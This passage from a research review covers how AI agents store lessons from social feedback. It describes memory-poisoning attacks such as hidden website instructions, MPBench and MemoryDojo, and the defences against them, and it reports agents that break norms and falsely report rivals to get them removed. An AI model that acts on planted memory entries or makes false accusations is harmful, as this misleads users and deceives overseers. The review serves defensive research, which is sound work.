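All four models improved and then declined. The middle column exaggerates this pattern, because the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the last one, and GPT-5.5 solved only one extra puzzle at its peak. Still, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each fell 11 puzzles from their peak, which is hard to explain by noise alone. Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points above its score without memory, although Zhang and colleagues describe every model as ending at or below that score.

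Long prompts don't seem to cause the harm. Padding the prompt from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 3.6 points and GPT-5.5's by only 2.2. Part of the harm comes from how heavily the solver relies on its notes. An automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy with a badly degraded memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, and the resulting prompt includes an instruction to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint.

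### Three ways to spoil one norm

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms behind the decline, and a single norm can illustrate all of them. Suppose the office assistant posts status reports in the operations channel, where people normally welcome them. One morning it posts a report while engineers are using the channel to deal with an outage, and one replies, "Not now, please." The right lesson is "no status reports in this channel during an incident". The faulty versions of this lesson below are hypothetical, but the puzzle results beside them are real.

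Repeated rewriting can combine lessons from unlike cases. The store may also hold a record of a designer who wanted a shorter report, and another of the rebuke about the company-wide channel. A model that treats all three as complaints about status reports might write, "During an incident, post a short report in the project's channel," which nobody asked for. GPT-5.4 made similar mixtures when it had to consolidate after every step. One of its entries about frames also included a search for matching shapes outside the frame and a coloured mark in the middle of each match, a combination that no family of puzzles uses. The model could tell the families apart when it had time. When it could decide what to keep, it stored examples of all six, but only after 71 steps and 568 examples.

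Repeated rewriting can remove the conditions from a lesson. After a few rewrites, the note might read "avoid status reports in the operations channel at busy times", and after a few more, "avoid posting in the operations channel". An assistant that followed the last version wouldn't even report an outage there. Zhang and colleagues traced one entry that began with instructions for mirroring the objects inside a frame. A later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and the final one replaced recolouring with a shift in position. In another run, GPT-5-mini rewrote a lesson about the largest object 50 times. The first version mentioned "max size", but the last referred only to an unspecified numeric attribute.

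Repeated rewriting can overfit a note to a narrow run of incidents. If the next three incidents are all database failures on Monday mornings, the note could become "don't post the Monday report when the database is down", and the assistant would then post its report during a security breach on a Thursday. When Zhang and colleagues kept giving the model puzzles from one family, it continued to solve those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations of them.

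A community will correct these errors more readily when they lead to visible mistakes. Somebody will probably object when an agent follows the Monday rule, but an agent that follows the rule against posting in the channel at all only stays silent, so that rule can go uncorrected, like the imaginary rules in NormGym.

An agent that learns from sanctions is learning from its failures, and it can draw false lessons from them. In one run, Zhang and colleagues included failed attempts in the material for consolidation, hoping the model would prune bad entries. It ended with five entries, two of which described the same non-existent rule. The model had derived that rule from a line that recurred in its own faulty code. An assistant could likewise mistake one of its own habits for a community norm.

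### Which part of the update does the damage

To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do to its stored lessons as it worked through the same stream of puzzles. In this version, it had to update the store after every puzzle. The scores are percentages at step 400.

| What the memory allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6 |
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2 |
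| Add lessons only, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Add lessons only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep each solved puzzle as a separate record | 76.6 |

Letting the model delete lessons but not rewrite them raised accuracy by about 21 points. Hiding the old lessons while the model wrote new ones raised it by 20 points compared with showing them, presumably because a faulty lesson influences the next. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but they report no repeat runs for the restricted versions, and the two effects are about the same size. Hiding the old lessons is impractical, because the model can't avoid duplicating lessons it can't see. When it updated after every eight puzzles, it accumulated almost five times as many lessons, and hiding the old ones no longer helped.

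Even the best of these versions performed worse than keeping separate records, so the model loses something the first time it turns an experience into a lesson. The results suggest that a harness that stores norms should write a new note when a norm changes and delete the old one, instead of repeatedly editing the same note. The cultural study's norm notes were useful, but its agents revised them only three to five times, so the notes may not stay useful after many more revisions.

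### Keeping the records

A memory of solved puzzles, kept as separate records, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 38.6% to 76.6%. Those records contained correct solutions, which an agent at work seldom has. But separate records also helped in a simulated household, where each one summarised an ordinary attempt. GPT-5.4-mini completed 91.1% of tasks there with all the records in its prompt, between 57.1% and 75.3% with three methods that consolidated them, and 51.6% with no memory. However, in tests with everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one of the consolidation methods and at most 70% with any set of records.

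Records of events suit conditional norms because they can preserve a condition that nobody has recognised as one. For example, a record might say that on Tuesday, during an outage, the assistant posted its report and an engineer replied, "Not now, please." Even if the model thought at the time that the report was too long, the record still includes the outage. A later reader can work out the norm from this record, but not from the lesson "avoid posting in the operations channel".

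Another remedy is to let the agent choose when to consolidate. Such an agent filled its store with records and wrote few general lessons, and over 400 steps it generally solved more puzzles than an agent that had to consolidate every time. The improvement seems to come mostly from the records. An agent with only the lessons did no better than one with no memory, and an agent that could only keep or delete records did as well as one that could also consolidate.

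In a comparison over ten runs, having a choice did not consistently help. The agent with a choice scored higher when it updated after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%), but lower when it updated after every eight (39.8% against 47.8%) or every 32 (55.4% against 59.0%). Updating less often helped more than having a choice, probably because the model saw more examples of each family before it had to generalise. This fits the cultural study, where one update per session worked better than one per turn.

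Zhang and colleagues expect that agents will eventually need abstraction, because raw histories keep growing while an agent is in use and their contents are hard to combine for a new situation. Sanctions are short, though, so records of them may not become too large for some time. If a record of one rebuke took 200 tokens (an invented figure), 1,000 of them would take 200,000, or a fifth of a million-token window. Strong models can use records on that scale. Claude Opus 5 solved 87.6% of the grid puzzles with about 250,000 tokens of solved examples in its prompt, and 86.0% with three times as many examples (733,000 tokens), so past some point more records only make the prompt longer. A thousand rebukes might also do harm, if long records of other people's objections affect an agent as long records of defection did in the social dilemmas.

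### Testing a lesson on near misses

If an agent has to generalise, it can at least test a lesson before storing it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, propose that the agent write each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check. The harness then tries the lesson out temporarily on three sets of cases. Eight are cases where it should help. Sixteen are meant to expose a lesson that is too broad, including near misses that look similar but call for different behaviour. Another sixteen are tasks the agent could already do. The harness stores the lesson only if

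gain ≥ 3%, failures ≤ 5%, damage ≤ 1%

on the three sets respectively. One failure in sixteen is already 6.25%, so in practice the lesson has to pass all of the cases designed to catch it out. That is a strict test but not a guarantee, because a rule that fails 17% of the time would still pass sixteen cases in a row about one time in twenty.

One of their examples closely resembles a norm that has lost its condition. An agent had learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The rule failed 3 of the 16 cases because some requests containing that word were about adding a second event, cancelling one or changing a reminder. The harness narrowed the rule to apply only when a request was to change an event's time and exactly one event matched. The narrower rule passed all 16 cases and kept about three-quarters of the original benefit.

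Without the cases designed to catch broad lessons, the failure rate rose from 5.0% to 18.6%, and the share of stored lessons that later did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. The effect on ordinary success was smaller. On a test of web tasks, for example, the agent's success rate fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. Tang and colleagues used older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, and newer models might write better lessons to begin with.

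The method needs some way to check the outcome, and most of the tests came with a program that did this. When a language model judged the outcomes instead, 9.4% of the stored lessons did harm, only slightly better than with no near misses. Outcomes are harder to check for norms. Obvious near misses for the incident norm would be a status report on a quiet day, a status report in another channel during an outage, and an update about the outage itself. But the assistant can't test these by posting forty messages to see which ones annoy people. If the harness has kept its episodic records, the assistant could use those instead, since every earlier report that drew no objection is a near miss with a known result.

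### Lessons linked to their evidence

A harness can also keep both the lesson and the record, with a link between them. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built such a system, WikiTrace, in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. After each task, a model writes up to three short lessons, each covering what to do and when. Every lesson links to a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full transcript. The system never edits, merges or deletes a lesson. On a new task, the agent sees all the lessons and is instructed to open the source of any lesson that is too vague to act on, conflicts with another, or comes from a failed attempt.

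To learn how memory causes failures, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failure with a successful run and traced 52% of them to a stored entry that the agent had followed. Of these failures, 70 involved a wrong entry and 41 involved a correct entry that didn't apply. In another 45 the agent misused a sound entry, and in 28 it overlooked a better one.

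The agent's average score over eight sets of tasks was 90.2 with linked lessons, 87.0 with the same lessons unlinked, and 79.5 with no memory. Of the tasks it could normally do, it failed 4.5% with linked lessons, 6.5% with unlinked lessons, and 9.7% when run again without memory, so both kinds of memory made it steadier overall.

Most of the improvement came from the lessons themselves. Three established methods, one of which keeps revising a shared list of rules, averaged between 80.3 and 81.7 on the same tasks. The unlinked lessons may have done better because each came from a single occasion and stated when it applied, but the methods also differ in other ways.

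The links don't explain all of the last 3.2 points either. The agent with links also had the prompt encouraging it to check its lessons, and in three simulated worlds it did better than the agent without links even in runs where it never opened a source. It also reported relying on fewer lessons in those runs, so some of the benefit may come from greater scepticism, as with the prompt that told GPT-5.4 to treat its memory as a hint.

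For the incident norm, a link would let the assistant trace "avoid posting in the operations channel" back to the outage and recover the missing condition. But the assistant may not open the link. Lee and colleagues' agent opened a source in 44% of runs on hard tasks and 22% on easy ones, and posting a report is a very easy task. Links should be most useful for lessons from sanctions. On two of the benchmarks, lessons from failed attempts helped more than lessons from successful ones, but they also caused more new failures, and links reduced that harm. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, a link doesn't show that a lesson is correct. It offers even less protection against an entry that somebody has planted along with its evidence.

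### The prompt, a shared file or an adapter

All these remedies keep lessons as text. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (October 2026) compared storing lessons as text with storing them in small additions to the model's weights. Their agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B and attempted the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web searches and other tools. It solved 64 on the first attempt. After each failure, it drew a lesson from its own transcript, and the researchers tried storing these lessons in three places.

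One option was to place the agent's reflection in the prompt for the next attempt. Another was to distil the reflections from many tasks into a shared file called Skills.md. In the third, the agent turned its reflection into about 24 short examples of better behaviour and trained an adapter on them. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model and removed. Each adapter added at most about 0.02% to the number of weights in training and took about eight minutes to make, including the reflection. The original weights stayed fixed, but an agent with an adapter attached no longer strictly has fixed weights.

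The agent solved 92 of the 165 tasks with adapters and about 75 with the reflections in the prompt. Three plain attempts with no lessons solved about 82. The full adapter method recovered 27.7% of the initial failures, compared with 18.1% for the shared file. However, the adapter method included an extra attempt without the adapter whenever the adapter failed, and these attempts recovered 7 of its 28 tasks. The adapters alone recovered 21 tasks, or 20.8% of the failures, so their lead over the shared file would be small if the file had no such extra attempt.

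A reflection in the prompt disappears when the session ends, while a shared file lasts but has to leave things out to fit in the model's context window. The examples from the 101 failures came to about 362,000 tokens, more than the model's 262,144-token window, and the full transcripts came to 2.7 million. Any file short enough to load therefore has to be consolidated, with the risks that Zhang and colleagues describe.

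An adapter stores a lesson without using the context window, but the agent doesn't always benefit from it. Across three benchmarks, 67.3% of the repairs that worked once also worked on the second and third encounters, compared with 42.9% for plain retries. Merging lessons hurt performance in weights as well as in text. A single adapter trained on all the failures recovered at most 16.7% of them. Choosing the wrong adapter was even worse, recovering 9.6%, which is less than a plain retry.

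The method would be a poor way to keep a norm because the agent always makes its first attempt without an adapter and loads one only after it has failed. An office assistant built this way would post its report during every incident and use what it had learned only after someone objected. Developers could load the adapter from the start whenever a task resembled an earlier failure, but this would remove one of the safeguards that Kansal and colleagues rely on to stop lessons from interfering with tasks the agent can already do.

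In the terms of Leibo and colleagues' theory, an adapter is a step towards an implicit norm, so it is hard to change. People can't read it and have to retrain it to correct it. Adapters also work only with the model they were trained on. When the company moves its assistant to a newer model, it can keep the notes but needs new adapters, which it can train if it has kept the written reflections.

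## False norms planted in an agent's memory

The faulty lessons described so far began with real events that the model or the harness misread, dropped or distorted in rewriting. An outsider can also plant a lesson that was false from the start. Suppose the office assistant summarises a supplier's planning document in which one sentence falsely claims that colleagues have complained about status reports in the project's channel. If the assistant saves that sentence, its memory store contains a false norm.

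An agent that learns norms from social feedback is especially vulnerable to false norms planted in its memory. It can check a claim about a program by running the program, but a norm exists only in how people treat one another's behaviour, and most of the evidence for it reaches the agent as text. The agent can't tell from the text of a reported complaint whether anyone complained. After the session, the source is no longer available and the model has only its own note to go by.

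A planted norm has an advantage over a real rebuke because it can state the rule outright, whereas the assistant has to infer what it did wrong from "Not here, please." If we assume, for illustration, that every stage succeeds 90% of the time, a planted norm that skips the inference stage changes the assistant's behaviour in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases, compared with 0.9⁵, or about 59%, for the rebuke. A harness improved to keep more real lessons will also keep more false ones, unless it can treat the two differently.

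None of the studies below planted a social norm. The closest examples are false statements about company policy or a user's preferences, so applying the results to norms is an inference.

### From direct access to ordinary documents

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases: writing it, storing it, retrieving it, acting on it, sharing it with other agents or users, and forgetting it or rolling it back. An attack can enter in one phase and do damage in another, sometimes weeks later, so a check on a single session can't cover both the entry and the damage.

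The survey also shows that attackers now need little access. AgentPoison, from 2024, assumed that the attacker could write directly into the agent's memory store. It succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. MINJA, from 2025, only required the attacker to send queries that led the agent to write the harmful records itself. In more recent attacks, the attacker has no direct contact with the agent and only has to influence a web page or document that it reads while working.

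Companies have already tried this on commercial assistants. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that carry hidden instructions telling the visitor's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft's security researchers found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These counts of attempts don't show how many assistants saved the instruction. Because the instruction arrives as part of the user's own request, a harness that treats all user input as trusted could easily accept it.

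### Three conditions for harm

A planted entry does harm only if the agent saves it (W), the harness later retrieves it (R), and it changes what the agent does (B). The chance of all three is

P(harm) = P(W) × P(R given W) × P(B given W and R)

Published success rates often cover only one or two of these factors. Lin and colleagues give the example of InjecMEM, an attack that succeeded in 76.6% of cases where the harness retrieved the planted entry but only 35.6% overall. The entry must therefore have been saved and retrieved about 46% of the time.

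The same caution applies to the two headline figures in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack. The attacker controls only material that the agent comes across while working, such as web pages, emails, files and tool output. The attacker can't read or edit the memory, change the agent's standing instructions, pose as the user or watch the agent reason, and doesn't know which model the agent runs on.

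Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw, the agent from the inbox deletion, and Hermes, another open-source agent, both running on gpt-oss-120b. In the first session, the agent did a task that involved the planted material, and a judge model then checked the agent's memory store for the false instruction. In the second session, a user made a related request, and the researchers checked whether the agent's response reflected the instruction.

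The first measure, the attack success rate, is how often the agent saved the planted entry, whether or not the entry later had any effect. It averaged 50.46%. The second, the retrieval success rate, averaged 41.05%. Despite its name, it measures how often a saved entry changed the agent's behaviour. To estimate the chance that an attack works from start to finish, the last column below multiplies the two rates for each kind of attack and averages the results. All figures are percentages.

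| Agent | Saved the entry | Acted on it later, if saved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25 | 17.40 | 5.3 |
| Hermes | 66.67 | 64.70 | 42.7 |
| Average | 50.46 | 41.05 | 24.0 |

Hermes saved planted entries about twice as often as OpenClaw, but the whole attack worked about eight times as often on Hermes. Hermes's instructions encourage it to save more, and its harness loads the saved memory into every new session, while OpenClaw's model has to decide to search its memory. Loading memory into every session gives an agent its real norms without a search, but it also loads any false ones that were saved.

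The attack most like a planted norm was a false statement of policy with no command in it. OpenClaw saved these statements in 8.33% of cases and acted on 5.93% of those it saved, so the attack succeeded about 0.5% of the time. Against Hermes, it succeeded about 27% of the time. An office assistant's exposure to false norms would therefore depend heavily on how its harness handles memory.

Both agents ran on the same model, and other models may behave differently. In the email, Slack and web cases, the test put the planted text directly into the prompt and labelled it as untrusted external data. This ensured that the agent read the text, but the label also gave a warning that a real agent might not get. The benchmark doesn't cover memory shared by several users, which office assistants usually have.

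### Why injection detectors miss false norms

Many developers already screen incoming text for prompt injection, meaning commands hidden in material that a model reads. Dash and colleagues tested four such defences against their attacks. The best, PromptArmor, uses a model with 70 billion parameters. It flagged 67.67% of the attacks and 1.00% of harmless texts. It caught 84.44% of the attacks with explicit signals, such as commands to remember something, but 42.50% of those without. Adapting the defences to memory poisoning helped two of them somewhat and made PromptArmor slightly worse.

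In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent simulated office assistants misleading emails and calendar invitations. A GPT model asked to look for prompt injection caught 85% of the messages written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite requests or statements of fact. Across five memory systems and four models, the assistants saved about 98% of the planted messages, and these messages changed the assistants' later behaviour about 60% of the time.

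Real norms also tend to be phrased as polite requests and statements of fact, so a detector strict enough to block "the company channel is for announcements" when it is false would also block the same statement when it is true.

### One planted entry over many sessions

MPBench looks at one later session. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues followed a planted entry for up to 60 later sessions. They built 155 series of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack, with each task in its own session. The planted text appeared once, in the result of a tool call, and the attacker did nothing further. The main tests used GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems.

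Each cell below gives two percentages, the first for plainly worded text and the second for text that a language model had reworded to suit the memory system. The table covers the series that stayed within one kind of work.

| Memory system | Saved at least in part | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Series affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 → 98 | 90 → 93 | 21 → 44 | 46 → 71 |
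| Memora | 98 → 99 | 86 → 93 | 20 → 30 | 39 → 67 |
| Letta | 99 → 96 | 65 → 72 | 15 → 46 | 17 → 51 |
| Mem0 | 61 → 77 | 57 → 72 | 8 → 21 | 15 → 40 |
| Graphiti | 98 → 100 | 33 → 31 | 8 → 9 | 25 → 30 |

Four of the systems nearly always saved the planted text, so most of the differences between them arose later. Graphiti stores whole sessions but retrieves only short facts extracted from them, which often omitted the planted text. In A-MEM, rewording the text barely changed how often the harness saved or retrieved it but doubled how often the agent acted on it. The rates also varied with the model. With GPT-5.4 mini and Letta, the harness retrieved the reworded text in 82% of later tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 5%.

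Monitoring the agent only when it first reads the text would miss much of the harm. When the agent used A-MEM and read the reworded text, it did what the attacker wanted in 19% of the sessions where it first met the text and in 44% of later tasks. The rate was higher in later tasks for all five systems.

Part of the reason may be that the agent copies planted instructions. When it acts on one, the harness saves a record of the session that includes the instruction. With A-MEM and the reworded text, 63% of the sessions that retrieved any planted material retrieved at least one such copy. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries supporting the same instruction can make it look like an established requirement. A false norm could gain support this way in an office. After the assistant has posted its reports outside the project's channel for a month, its own records show that it did so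 without complaint.

In the longer series that mixed different kinds of work, agents acted on the planted text less often as more sessions passed, except with Letta, which keeps a core block of memory always in view. Yang and colleagues also found that first loading the memory with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation helped. The share of later tasks affected was then at most 5.3% in any system, and zero for Letta. Even a low rate adds up over a series, though, and 45% of the series with Memora included at least one harmful act. That may be enough for an attacker who needs the agent to make only one payment. A false norm about where to post reports does most of its damage through repetition, so the falling rate does more to limit that damage.

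### What the defences cost

Memory defences are easy to make safe if losing useful memories is acceptable. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the loss of usefulness in a memory system made by the author's own company. Across 120 questions about long chat histories, adding three false statements per question, or about 1.2% of the store, cut the agent's accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%. The statements contained no commands, and the system's screen, which had caught 83% of the hidden commands in a separate test, rejected none of the 360. Karunanidhi argues that a better screen of the same type wouldn't help, because the statements' only flaw is that they are false, and the screen has nothing to check them against.

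The system's second defence ranks entries from untrusted sources lower. Leaving out some smaller terms, it scores each entry as

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

where similarity measures how closely the entry matches the question, and trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted material. An untrusted entry therefore outranks a trusted one when its advantage in similarity is more than 0.7w_t/w_s. With the weights the company shipped (w_t = 0.15, w_s = 0.60), that threshold was 0.175. The false statements echoed the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of about 0.32, and the defence made no detectable difference.

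Raising w_t to 0.35 and lowering w_s to 0.45 moved the threshold to 0.544 and raised accuracy to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then removed the false statements and labelled the true evidence as untrusted instead. Accuracy fell from 85.8% without the ranking to 4.2% with it, and the harness retrieved none of the evidence for any question. A newcomer learning a community's norms is close to this extreme case, since nearly everything it needs to know comes from other people. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, which would keep the rest of the space safe while still letting some outside material through, but nobody has tested this yet.

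*Recording where an entry came from* helps only if that information survives when the agent rewrites the entry. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) notes that when an agent rewrites a web page in its own words, the result looks like one of its own harmless memories. Louck proposes attaching the true origin to each entry and to everything derived from it, so that untrusted material can never authorise an action. This causes a problem when the agent consolidates many entries into one lesson. Suppose one entry in twenty comes from an untrusted source. A lesson drawn from ten entries then has about a 40% chance of including at least one untrusted entry, in which case no part of the lesson can be used to authorise an action.

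*Separating trusted from untrusted entries* can be less wasteful if the agent can still use untrusted entries that pass a check. In *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the main model never reads untrusted memories directly. A second model, which cannot act, searches them, and the harness releases an entry only after a person or a checking model has confirmed its exact text. Jiang and colleagues compared PerMIT with other defences on a test of attacks that lie dormant between sessions. With GPT-5.4 and an ordinary searchable memory, the undefended agent scored 99% for usefulness, but 20% of the attacks succeeded. Disabling untrusted tools stopped the attacks but cut usefulness to 67%. PerMIT also stopped them, with usefulness at 83% when the model did its own checking.

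The checking may have mattered less than the separation. When Jiang and colleagues set the system to approve every request, attacks still succeeded at most 10% of the time with each of the four models tested. The separation protects against commands better than against false beliefs. Jiang and colleagues stress that "trusted" in their system refers to where a value came from and who authorised it, so a confirmed entry can still be wrong.

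*Expiry* would eventually remove false norms, but Lin and colleagues warn that rules based on how recently or how often an agent has used an entry can keep harmful entries and discard good ones. The copies in MemoryDojo show how this could happen, because each new copy has a fresh date. A harness could instead measure an entry's age from the original event, but it would then also delete true norms that seldom apply, such as where to post reports in the week of a launch.

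Deleting an entry found to be false can also remove useful memories, because the harness has to delete whatever it derived from that entry. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that does this. When it summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the score on questions about the conversation fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased only 3.8%, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A harness that keeps its lessons small and draws each from only a few turns can therefore remove a false norm without losing much else. LinEra can also rebuild some of the erased memories from what remains.

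### Telling a real rebuke from a fake one

To learn norms, an agent has to accept rebukes from people it doesn't know. Suppose it posts a report in the operations channel, and a contractor it has never dealt with replies, "Not here, please." The contractor may be passing on a real norm or may have invented one, and the message would have the same wording and source either way.

A defence that checks entries before saving them will probably reject both. Torres and colleagues built one in three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model scores each entry, and the harness calculates its risk as

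risk = type × (1 − origin)

where an instruction counts as 1.0 for type, an email from an untrusted sender as 0.2 for origin, and one from inside the organisation as 0.8. An untrusted sender's instruction thus has a risk of 0.8, above the cut-off of 0.6, and the harness discards it even if it is true. A colleague's instruction has a risk of only 0.2, so the harness will keep it if it looks useful, even if it is false. A further check at retrieval removes behavioural rules unless their source is trusted.

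This worked fairly well as a defence. At the strictest level, with the check at retrieval, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average with three of the models and 20% with Llama 3.1 8B, though the attackers made no attempt to get around it. The measured loss of usefulness was small, but the tests covered contacts, deadlines and meetings in a simulated working week. They included no norms learned from strangers, which these checks are likely to throw away.

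Source records can work better against one type of fake, a report of a rebuke that never happened. If the harness logs where each entry came from, the complaint in the supplier's document will have a document as its source and no matching message in any channel, while the contractor's objection will have a message, a time and the post it answered. This works only if the harness keeps the log, since the model could repeat the supplier's claim as though it had seen the complaint. The log can prove that the contractor objected, but that doesn't show that anyone else in the channel agrees.

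For that, the assistant needs evidence from other members. PerMIT has a version for communities in which an entry becomes available to everyone without further checks once enough users have confirmed it. If an entry needs N confirmations, an attacker controls f of the accounts, and each honest reviewer spots a false entry with probability q, the chance that it passes without a dispute is at most

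(1 − q)^(N − f)

If an entry needs ten confirmations and an attacker controls four accounts, a false entry is accepted only if six honest reviewers also confirm it. The chance of this is below 0.01% if honest reviewers spot 80% of false entries, but about 26% if they spot only 20%. Adding reviewers helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

This approach should suit norms better than facts, which many people can get wrong together. A norm is a shared classification, so members' confirmations are direct evidence of whether they share it. However, the reviewers have to be members who know the group's customs. In the live test by Jiang and colleagues, up to 90 agents running on the same family of models reviewed one another's entries. None of 12 planted entries became available to everyone, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as about 22%. A small team may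 also never produce ten confirmations of any entry.

The assistant can check, without asking anyone to vote, whether other people post reports in the operations channel and whether anyone objects, a comparison the NormGym agents tended to neglect. If it waits for a second rebuke before pinning a norm, that rebuke should come from a different person who isn't working with the first or repeating the same invented story.

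Until it has such evidence, the assistant could follow a stranger's prohibition more readily than it accepts a stranger's permission. Moving a report to another channel for a week does little harm if the contractor was wrong, so the assistant could comply for now and keep the note as unconfirmed. It should be much slower to accept a claim that people here don't mind sharing figures with suppliers. This approach isn't perfectly safe, because a false prohibition could stop the assistant from reporting an outage, and a person would need to decide those cases. Source records also don't protect anyone from a member who makes a false accusation through the community's own reporting channel, because the record will correctly identify the source.

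## False reports and records kept by the community

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied false accusations among competing agents that can gain from having a rival punished. Their remedy is for the platform to keep a record of each agent's conduct. This record is also an alternative to the private memories described so far.

### Agents that can report their rivals

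The agents compete for 15 rounds in one of three simulated settings. In the first, they advertise products, and 64 simulated users each vote for the post they like best. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer. In the third, agents fish a shared lake that starts with 3,000 fish, and each agent may take up to 100 a round. The stock regrows, but if it falls below 100, the fishery closes for everyone.

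Every agent's prompt states the norms, which Ye and Steinhardt adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations fisheries code. The harness keeps the norms in the agent's context throughout, along with the agent's last five rounds. In any round, an agent may report others and give a reason. The only sanction is permanent removal, after which an agent earns nothing more.

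Half of the agents are meant to misbehave. For the main experiment, Ye and Steinhardt created them by fine-tuning Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The other half were trained in an equivalent way on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the bad agents were given hostile prompts instead. Some were told to win at all costs, while others were explicitly told to get rivals removed with false reports.

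### When any report removes its target

In the simplest scheme, the platform removes any agent that another agent reports. GPT-5 mini, which took no part in the competition, judged afterwards who had really broken a norm.

The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke norms more often than the others. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed a much higher share of false reports, although nothing in their training concerned reporting. One reported an agent with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". As a result, the platform removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. The same thing happened when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with gpt-oss-120b.

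In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports, and the platform removed violators faster than compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference between the settings to self-interest. A marketing agent gains when any rival is removed, honest or not, while a fisher gains most when the platform removes an agent that overfishes, which is usually one that is breaking the norms.

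This is plausible, but removing a moderate fisher also leaves more fish for everyone else. Fishers may have found it easier to be accurate because they see everyone's last harvest, while marketers see only the most popular posts and chatbots see only their last opponent's answer. Despite seeing these harvests, fishers whose prompts told them to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

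### A reliability score for each agent

One improvement is to check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, because checking every report with a large one would cost too much. The small model reads the norms, the reporter's reason and the target's last three rounds of actions, and the platform removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. This scheme doesn't penalize false reporters, so they can try again next round. A harsher version removes the reporter when a report fails the check, but this also removes reporters who made an honest mistake.

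Their best scheme, EscRepVote, gives each agent a reliability score based on its past reports:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty)

where v is the number of its reports that passed the check. This is a Beta-Binomial estimate, a standard way of estimating how often something is true from a count of successes and failures. The 2 and the 3 give every newcomer the score it would have if two of three earlier reports had been valid. In a plain estimate the penalty would be f, the number of reports that failed the check. EscRepVote uses

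penalty = 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)

so the first false report costs 3, the second 6 and the third 9.

Suppose a new agent, A, reports agent B. A's reliability is 2/3, and the platform adds it to B's suspicion score. The platform runs a check when a suspicion score reaches 2/3, so A's report alone triggers one. If the check finds no violation, B stays and its suspicion score returns to zero. A's penalty becomes 3, and its reliability falls to 2/(3 + 3), or 0.33. A's next report will add only 0.33 to its target's suspicion score, so the platform won't run a check until it receives another report against the same target. If A's first report had been valid, A's reliability would have risen to 3/4.

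The table shows what happens to an agent that has filed only false reports and how many valid reports it would then need to regain its starting score.

| False reports | Reliability, plain estimate | Reliability, EscRepVote | Valid reports to recover, plain estimate | Valid reports to recover, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

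With the plain estimate, an agent can always offset each false report with two valid ones. Out of 300 reports, it could file 100 false ones and still end with its starting score, compared with only nine under EscRepVote.

The growing penalty eventually lowers the reliability of honest agents too. A reporter that is right nine times out of ten has a reliability of 0.73 after ten reports but only 0.36 after a hundred. This hardly matters over 15 rounds, but it would in a record that a company kept for years. Some of the "false" reports might also be honest disagreements. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues point out in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* that judging whether somebody has broken a norm is subjective in communities such as Wikipedia, and members may legitimately disagree about borderline cases.

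### Fewer wrongful removals

At the same rate of correct removals, the best scheme removed half as many compliant agents as the simplest one. The table gives Ye and Steinhardt's overall score for each scheme, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random. If a scheme's removal rate for violators is a constant multiple of its rate for compliant agents, the score equals that multiple. A score of 2 then means a violator is twice as likely to be removed as a compliant agent. The first three columns are for the fine-tuned agents and the last two for agents with hostile prompts.

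| Scheme | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Chatbots told to win at all costs | Chatbots told to file false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove after any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 2.18 | 0.74 |
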